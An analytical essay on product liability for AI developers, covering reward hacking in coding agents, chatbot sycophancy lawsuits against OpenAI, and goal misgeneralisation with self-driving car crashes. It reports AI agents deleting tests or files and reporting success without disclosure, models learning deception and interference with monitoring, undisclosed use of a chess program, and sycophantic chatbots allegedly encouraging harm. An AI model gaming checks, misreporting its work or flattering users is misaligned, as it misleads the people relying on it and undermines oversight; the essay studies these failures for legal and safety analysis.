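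Rogero reports that learning to cheat drastically increased a model's other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer that tested the model mainly through chat would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

The remedy that worked best was **inoculation prompting**, telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training does not also reinforce a habit of defying them. Rogero cautions that researchers do not fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommended it as one of several layers of protection.

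Anthropic's study helps claimants by closing off an argument that developers could still make after the research on emergent misalignment, namely that the effect came mainly from deliberately bad data. The model in this study learned the bad behaviour because a developer's ordinary type of training rewarded it. Inoculation prompting also looks like a cheap alternative design, since it changes an instruction rather than the whole training process. But it is designed to stop cheating from spreading into worse conduct, and would not necessarily have stopped the agent from deleting the customer's tests.

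### Whether some developers have a safer design

If some developers already sell agents that rarely cheat, an injured customer can ask why others do not. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

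| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

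Ability might account for some of it. A model that can usually do the job honestly has less to gain from cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper, faster line. But AISI found no clear trend with capability, and the studies that Rogero collects disagree about whether more capable models cheat more or less.

The best evidence that training affects cheating independently of ability comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 older models on realistic jobs such as searching server logs. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had similar success rates (87.9% and 88.5%), but o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs and Opus 4.5 in none. The least successful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cheated in only 0.8% of runs.

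Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and first stage of training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate example answers, and it cheated 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning instead, cheated 13.9% of the time. This suggests that the gap came from decisions DeepSeek's staff made after the first stage. It does not prove that reinforcement learning alone was the cause, because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after that stage.

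A low score on one test may not carry over to another. When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat, the cheating rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on the exact questions, but developers can still train on similar ones.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much the wording of a test can matter. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the model at the top of the table, that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and left a chess program accessible. The model used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answers. When Hoang added that "your own ability" meant the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of 5 games. Hoang thinks the original wording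 was ambiguous. That is fair, but an honest player who believed the program was allowed would have had no reason to leave it out of its final answers.

The Gray Swan figures therefore make it plausible that a safer design was feasible, without proving it for any particular model. Two other limitations would matter in court. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, too late to count under section 2(b) as an alternative to products sold before then. The cheating rate also does not measure usefulness, so an agent that gave up on every task would score 0%.

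Testing the same model before and after a change avoids both problems. Thaman reran the jobs after protecting the grader's files, restricting what the agent could read and checking each step. On average, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate slipped only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The original set-up had copied common practice, so the comparison suggests that common practice was careless and could be fixed with little loss of performance. Thaman's changes were to the environment, not the model. In the case of the deleted tests, the equivalent fix would be to lock the test files, which either the developer or the software firm could have done.

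### A foreseeable class with unforeseeable details

Developers could know by 2016 that a system which learns from a score may exploit it, and by June 2025 that commercial models rewrite the programs that grade them. A developer that released a coding agent after June 2025 had notice of the kind of failure that lost the customer two days of orders, in enough detail to suggest a safeguard. Under Mr Justice Burton's reasoning about infected blood, that developer could not use the development-risk defence.

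There are individual hacks, however, that no risk assessment could reasonably have listed in advance. Rogero recounts one from 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively. OpenAI had wanted to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality and built a scoring model to encourage it. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models in training began to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train further models.

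OpenAI would have had a good chance of noticing the goblin quirk, even without predicting it, if someone had read a sample of the highest-scoring answers and asked what they had in common. Developers can likewise catch much reward hacking that no one has thought of by reading the attempts that scored well and including some impossible exercises to see what the model does. If a developer skipped these steps, the fact that a particular cheat was new is a weak excuse.

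Developers have a stronger case when the scale or kind of harm was unexpected. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, much like the one AISI created by accident. A court could accept that Anthropic's earlier checks were reasonable for their time and still expect other developers to run that exercise now.

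The range of foreseeable failures has continued to expand. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. In the first round, when there was no earlier work to see, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as having failed. Before November 2026, a developer could plausibly say that it expected a rejected cheat to discourage other agents from cheating. It would now be on notice that a team of agents needs some way to keep rejected cheats out of its shared record.

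Even if the harm was foreseeable, the developer can still show under the risk-utility test that the available safeguards would have cost more than the harm they would have prevented. Thaman's results make that difficult when the safeguard is locking test files, which costs little, but easier when only an expert reader would recognise the cheat.

### Shortcuts that customers want

The developers' best reply is that training cannot easily separate cheating from ingenuity. Customers pay for agents that find quicker ways to do things. METR acknowledges that even when a program can check the answer, it can take specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimisation from a brittle trick.

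An action that counts as cheating on a benchmark may be useful to a customer. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. Rogero reports that the auditor attributed 63% of the successful solutions to retrieval of a known answer. Such retrieval spoils a test of programming skill, but a customer with a broken ordering system would be glad if the agent found a published fix. A developer that penalised all such retrieval would train the agent to do needless work.

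False alarms can also undo the benefit of a check. In the example with *p* = 0.3, an honest attempt earned 0.3 and a cheat earned 0.2. Suppose the check wrongly flags a quarter of honest attempts because they look too clever, and penalises them like cheats. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.175, which is less than 0.2, so training favours cheating again. A developer with an unreliable detector may have good reason not to use it in training.

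This reply has some merit for borderline conduct, such as using a chess program that nobody had clearly forbidden, but much less for the deleted tests. No customer who asks an agent to make the tests pass wants it to delete them and report success, and o3's answers about its own plan show that a model can sometimes recognise a violation that its training failed to prevent. The developer may be right that it could not remove the tendency without removing useful behaviour. If so, it knew it was selling an agent that still had the tendency, and it could have made the agent ask a person before deleting a test.

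## Flattery learned from users and the chatbot lawsuits

Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking in which the score is users' approval. Several families blame sycophancy for a relative's death, so American courts may rule on it before they rule on other forms of reward hacking, such as deleting a test.

### How approval becomes flattery

People usually judge an answer as soon as they read it. Someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may click the thumbs-up button right away and lose money on it a year later. The developer can train the chatbot on that rating without ever learning about the loss.

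*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported sycophancy in five leading AI assistants well before the lawsuits. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training on those preferences can reward flattery.

Developers combine approval with other scores, and the balance between them determines what the model learns. Suppose the main score gives an honest answer 0.4 points more than a flattering one. The developer then makes three changes to training, each of which gives the flattering answer an extra 0.15 points. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.25, so a developer that tested each change separately would see no problem. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training starts to favour it.

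### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the details.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

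OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the good results, and it launched the update.

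The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

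### A choice, an accident or an ignored warning

The model's flattery appears to have been emergent, in the sense that nobody at OpenAI asked for it. It came from a combination of changes, and the company's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

But OpenAI's staff chose the new reward signal, its weight and the release tests. The user trial had the same weakness as the reward signal, because both depended largely on whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial, so the good result was no evidence that it was safe.

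The testers' warning that the model seemed "slightly off" is limited evidence against OpenAI, because it did not identify a danger and such remarks are too common to delay every release over. OpenAI's admission that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" is more serious. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of its release process. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that sycophancy was unforeseeable under the expert standard in *Feldman*, the tetracycline case.

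A person harmed by the update could also point to an obvious safer design, the previous version, which OpenAI restored in about a day. However, the update was fully live for only a few days, and the best-known lawsuits are about earlier events.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam, helped him plan his death and offered to write a suicide note. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, missing warnings and negligence.

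The Raines blame their teenager's death on design choices that favoured agreeableness and validation. They say it was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly convinced that he had made a historic mathematical discovery, uses similar language in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), calling what happened to him "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices". Both the Raines and Brooks reject in advance any argument by OpenAI that the behaviour emerged unforeseeably.

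Some of the alleged defects came from written rules rather than training. The Raines cite a May 2024 revision of the Model Spec that told ChatGPT not to quit conversations about suicidal thoughts, as Particle.news' *Family’s Amended Suit Says OpenAI Weakened ChatGPT Self-Harm Rules Before Teen’s Death* reports. If they are right, ChatGPT kept talking because of that rule. The rule has a reasonable defence, since ending the conversation could leave a desperate person alone, and a jury would have to weigh that benefit against the danger.

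The Raines argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by using the technology that already blocks requests for copyrighted material in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The existing block is good evidence that blocking is feasible, but weaker evidence that it would do little harm, because a crude filter would also turn away people looking for help. The Raines also want mandatory age verification, and they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged Adam's messages but the company did not intervene.

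In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable" use. It said Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The point about foreseeability is weak, because OpenAI says it tests models' answers on topics "like suicide or health", and a company that tests for a kind of conversation has foreseen it. The repeated advice to seek help is a better defence, though its strength depends on what else ChatGPT wrote.

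OpenAI's admissions about the April update do not settle the case either, because Adam died two weeks before the update. He may have used the version that OpenAI later restored as the more balanced one, so the Raines need evidence about that version.

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with similar ones. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve. There is no reported ruling yet on whether ChatGPT was defective.

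### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" that OpenAI introduced to draw users into longer conversations, which bring in subscriptions and training data. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, since a useful assistant would also say yes more often than no. A former OpenAI researcher's review of Brooks's chats provides stronger evidence, finding that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

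Florida's account of ChatGPT's humanlike manner is inconsistent. The state alleges that ChatGPT imitates emotion because it predicts that a person would respond that way, which describes behaviour learned from text, but then calls the imitation "purposeful".

But the design claim does not require proof of purpose. Florida argues that ChatGPT fails the consumer-expectations test, that its risks outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. The alternatives it proposes are vague. One is ChatGPT without its "harm-causing features". Two others, following the advice of OpenAI's scientists and keeping its safety teams, are ways to run a company rather than designs for a product. These weaknesses may not defeat the claim, because Florida's highest court refused in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) to make claimants prove a reasonable alternative design.

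Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week in 2024 so it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If this is true, OpenAI disregarded a warning. But much of the evidence concerns the team that checked for catastrophic risks, and giving that team more time might not have revealed sycophancy.

In several of its other claims, Florida accuses OpenAI of deceptive marketing. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it knew or should have known otherwise, these claims are equally strong whether the danger came from a programmer's decision or from training.

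OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general argues that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). This argument uses the developer's second premise against it, since a court has more reason to restrict a product if nobody can predict what it will do. There is no reported decision on the injunction.

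### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI has stated its position on foreseeability and duty more directly in lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. In May 2026 the widow of one victim sued in federal court (*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*). According to the Florida Attorney General, who quotes her complaint, ChatGPT told the gunman what makes a shooting attract national attention, when the student union was busiest and, shortly before the attack, how his handgun worked.

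The problem here is compliance more than flattery. Many students might ask when the student union is busy, and the answer is harmless by itself. The allegations are strongest if ChatGPT should have recognised a pattern across the whole conversation. They imply that a safer system would look for such patterns and, on finding one, refuse to continue or alert a person.

OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI probably could not have known about this particular attack, but the legal test is generally whether it could have foreseen this kind of harm. Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes".

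The argument about duty is stronger. American courts generally impose no duty to warn of another person's crimes unless there is a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. The widow's best answer is that she is suing over what OpenAI's own product did, not only over a failure to warn.

In October 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The judge in *Garcia* accepted that a chatbot app can be a product, but she sits in a different federal district and her ruling does not bind this court. There is no reported ruling on OpenAI's request.

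### Features that people chose and habits that models learned

The complaints mix decisions that someone plainly made with behaviour that nobody specified.

| Alleged defect | Where it came from | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory switched on by default | OpenAI chose it | Leave it off until the user asks |
| No age check in the free version | OpenAI left it out | Verify ages and give minors a stricter version |
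| Drive for engagement | Alleged company goal | Reward and measure long-term benefit to users |
| Human-like persona | Partly chosen, partly learned | Use a plainer default style |
| Flattery | Learned from reward signals | Change the signals and test for sycophancy |
| Missing a dangerous pattern | Nobody specified it | Monitor whole conversations |

Design defects and emergent misbehaviour can reinforce each other. OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that this happens broadly. A claimant could therefore challenge the memory setting, which is easy to change, instead of the learned flattery.

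Who chose the behaviour hardly matters for a design claim, because the risk-utility test does not depend on intent. The plaintiffs insist that OpenAI acted deliberately, which helps them seek punitive damages but also commits them to proving more than a defect.

The distinction matters more for evidence and remedies. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. A jury can see that engineers built a feature and could remove it. A learned behaviour is harder to identify, and removing it may require retraining the model.

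The features a company chose may also have less to do with the injury than the flattery its model learned. An age check that only kept out children under 13 would have let Adam Raine through. An age check would have helped him only if OpenAI also gave older teenagers a safer version or involved their parents, and it would not have helped Brooks, who was an adult.

### What the defence can fairly say

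A user's own conduct can reduce or defeat a claim, for example if an adult deliberately tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. This defence is less persuasive when the user is a distressed teenager and the developer knows that people try such tricks.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, except when the defendant had the person in their care or when the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to the suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has no greater duty than a pastor. The Raines could answer that they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicide, which goes well beyond failing to refer him.

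Free speech is a serious objection to claims about what a chatbot wrote, especially if it gave accurate information that anyone could publish. The widow in the Florida State University case argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As in *Garcia*, claims about features such as age checks are less vulnerable to this objection than claims about flattery.

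Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At roughly the world average rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 50,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A death after heavy use therefore proves little by itself. Florida cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may have used it more.

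Chat logs can make an individual case much stronger because they show what the person believed before a conversation and how the model responded, but they cannot show what the person would have done if the model had answered differently.

### Settlements and later suits

Settlements may leave some of these questions unanswered. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several other families' suits, so no jury decided whether that app was defective.

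In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a newer suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The ruling addressed the suit's overlap with the California cases, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI can reply that in April 2025 it withdrew a flattering update that its trial users had liked. The withdrawal is some evidence against a plan to flatter users, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI should have tested for flattery before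 launch.

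## Distribution shift and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking and sycophancy start with a score that rewards the wrong thing, but a model trained on a sound score can fail too. Distribution shift occurs when customers use the model in conditions that were rare or absent in training. In goal misgeneralisation, the model has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Much of the legal evidence on such failures comes from fully or partly self-driving cars, because regulators and accident investigators publish detailed records of what went wrong.

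### When a rare condition becomes common

Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car and counts the miles in which it makes a mistake. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Miles with a mistake | Share of test miles | Share of real miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Roadworks | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |

The overall error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the car meets each condition:

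Testing: 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 10% ≈ 0.15%

Real use: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

The car makes four times as many mistakes per mile in real use, although nothing about the car has changed. A developer that looked only at the 0.15% average from testing might be honestly surprised. But in 100,000 test miles, the car would make about 50 mistakes in 500 miles of roadworks and about 100 in the other 99,500. Anyone who sorted the mistakes by type of road would have noticed the problem, and the developer could have checked how often its customers' routes pass through roadworks.

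A developer's surprise at a failure is easier to excuse if the condition that caused it never came up in testing, because sorting the test results could not have revealed the problem. A court would still have to ask whether a competent developer should have thought of the condition anyway, as almost anyone would in the case of roadworks.

### Untested uses, stated limits and a changing world

Whether a mismatch between training and use is a defect depends largely on how it arose. The claimant's case is strongest when customers used the product as the developer sold it, in conditions the developer should have expected but did not test. No firm buys a coding agent to work only on disposable copies of its systems, so a developer that trained and tested its agent only on such copies would struggle to argue that use on a customer's live system was unforeseeable.

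The developer may instead have told customers where the product would not work. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a system its **operational design domain**. For an automated vehicle, these conditions should include the speed range, roads, area and weather, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's test cars, for example, could switch to self-driving only on routes the company had mapped, but the human operator had to keep them out of heavy rain. Unlike a limit built into the software, a written limit protects people only if customers read and obey it. A developer that knows customers ignore the limit has foreseen that they will use the product outside it.

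The conditions an AI system works in can change after it is sold. Suppose a coding agent learned to use a command that archived old files, and a later version of the customer's software makes the same command delete them. If the developer sold a model that the customer downloaded, it can fairly say that the design was reasonable at the time of sale. That defence is weaker for a developer that runs the model on its own servers and can update it every week, especially under the new European Directive, which takes account of how long the developer kept control.

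### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

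The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would slow the car only gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

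The investigators wrote that pedestrians crossing mid-block "should be an anticipated safety risk" in city testing. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Uber also covered jaywalkers in its operator training, though not in its software, which is very strong evidence that it could foresee such crossings.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from lawsuits for damages, so a claimant would have to prove the same facts with other evidence.

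A defence that the behaviour emerged from training would have explained little of this failure, because people decided to discard the earlier positions and delay the braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. According to the Daily Herald, Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This suggests a safer design was feasible, but Uber revised the software after studying the crash, so the result does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar situation.

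### Drivers who stop watching

The Tempe operator was an employee instructed to watch the road. A company that sells a driving system to the public has even less control over how people use it.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

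In August 2025, a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla partly responsible and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that analysed the verdict from the defence side, calls it the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The jury blamed McGee more than Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) cites this to argue that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. That is a serious objection to the punitive damages, but not to finding a defect, because a careless user and a product that makes no allowance for carelessness can both contribute to the same death. Investigators of the Tempe crash had called prolonged distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, so a company that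 automates part of the driving should expect some drivers to look away.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the appeals court not to create a duty to adopt car features that are not standard in the industry. Industry practice is relevant evidence, but if it were a complete defence, no manufacturer would have to be safer than its least careful rivals.

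Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT, has also addressed the appeals court. Electrek, a trade outlet critical of Tesla, reports that his office's arguments overlap with a failed state bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems. The *Benavides* appeal was still pending in July 2026, so the case shows how one jury treated foreseeable inattention but does not yet bind other courts.

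### When the skill survives and the goal does not

Uber's system was bad at recognising a person with a bicycle, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal may pursue the wrong goal in the new conditions but do everything else well.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally how this can happen. Suppose the developer intends goal *U* and scores it correctly, but the behaviour that best serves *U* in every training situation also best serves another goal, *V*. The training scores then cannot distinguish an agent pursuing *U* from one pursuing *V*. Training may therefore produce an agent that pursues *V*, and nobody will see the difference until the agent meets a situation in which the two goals conflict. The result does not establish how often this happens.

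The classic demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

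More training of the same kind does not solve the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, which still produced an agent with the wrong goal. The coin was in the same place in every level, so training could not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall.

The more often the original researchers placed the coin randomly during training, the less often the agent ignored it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. A claimant could call this a cheap alternative design. But the coin's position was obviously the feature to vary, and the right feature is rarely so obvious for a commercial product.

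### The evidence from language models

There is less direct evidence of goal misgeneralisation in language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early case in which Gopher, a DeepMind language model, had learned to ask users for missing values before working out an arithmetic expression. It asked a question even when no values were missing. It seemed to have learned to always ask something, rather than to ask only for what it needed.

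The mistake was harmless, but a similar one could be serious in an agent that works for hours without supervision. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One possible remedy is to score each step of the agent's reasoning as well as the final result. The review notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics problems and does not show that step-by-step scoring would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal throughout a long task. A claimant who proposed such scoring as a safer design would need new experiments to show that it does.

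It is also hard to prove that a commercial model's training reward was correct, as the definition of goal misgeneralisation requires. CoinRun's whole reward can be stated in one sentence, but developers of language models combine many scores, including human ratings. The review points out that such feedback may reward the appearance of correctness. If it did, the score was faulty and the failure is closer to reward hacking. Liability need not depend on which term applies, because either way the complaint concerns how the developer trained and tested the model. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because correcting the score will not help if it was already right.

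### An agent that passes every test

A misgeneralised goal can leave no trace in test results, unlike the mistakes in the roadworks example, which were visible there. A coding agent whose only learned goal was a clean test report would get a perfect score as long as clean reports always coincided with working code, and more exercises of the same kind would not expose the goal.

A useful test requires different actions for the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such cases "distinguishing levels". Even a developer who has some can easily overlook them, because if they make up only 1 test in 1,000, an agent with the wrong goal can still score 99.9%. Training for a high average score then does little to correct the agent's goal, so the researchers studied training that instead tries to reduce the agent's worst shortfall from what it could have scored.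 They worked with simple game-like environments, not language models.

The developer can easily check which goal the coding agent has by putting a mistake in one of the tests, so that correct code fails it. An agent whose goal is working code will leave the failure in place and explain it, while an agent whose goal is a clean report may delete the test. The impossible exercises that Zhong and colleagues published in 2025 work in much the same way. If a developer released a coding agent after that and had tested it only on ordinary exercises, it could truthfully say that the agent had passed every test, but it would have to explain its choice of tests.

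The developer's best argument is that there are too many possible wrong goals to test for. Even in CoinRun, the agent might have learned to run right, to reach a wall or to go wherever the ground ended. Nobody could rule out every wrong goal for a model that can do thousands of tasks. A warning that "a model may have learned the wrong goal" would be too vague to count as a known risk under Mr Justice Burton's reasoning.

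But some wrong goals are easy to think of. An engineer can list what always accompanied success in training and ask which of those things a customer's job might lack. A clean report and the absence of anything valuable at risk would both be near the top of the list. It is reasonable to expect a developer to test for the items that could cause serious harm. If the agent was following some regularity that no engineer had noticed, the claim that its behaviour was unforeseeable is much stronger than it was for reward hacking.

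### Waymo's closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, faced a real version of the roadworks example when its robotaxis kept entering closed freeway lanes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp-closure signs | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
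| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software | Freeway trips began again on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

The account of events up to June comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The autumn figures come from new recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

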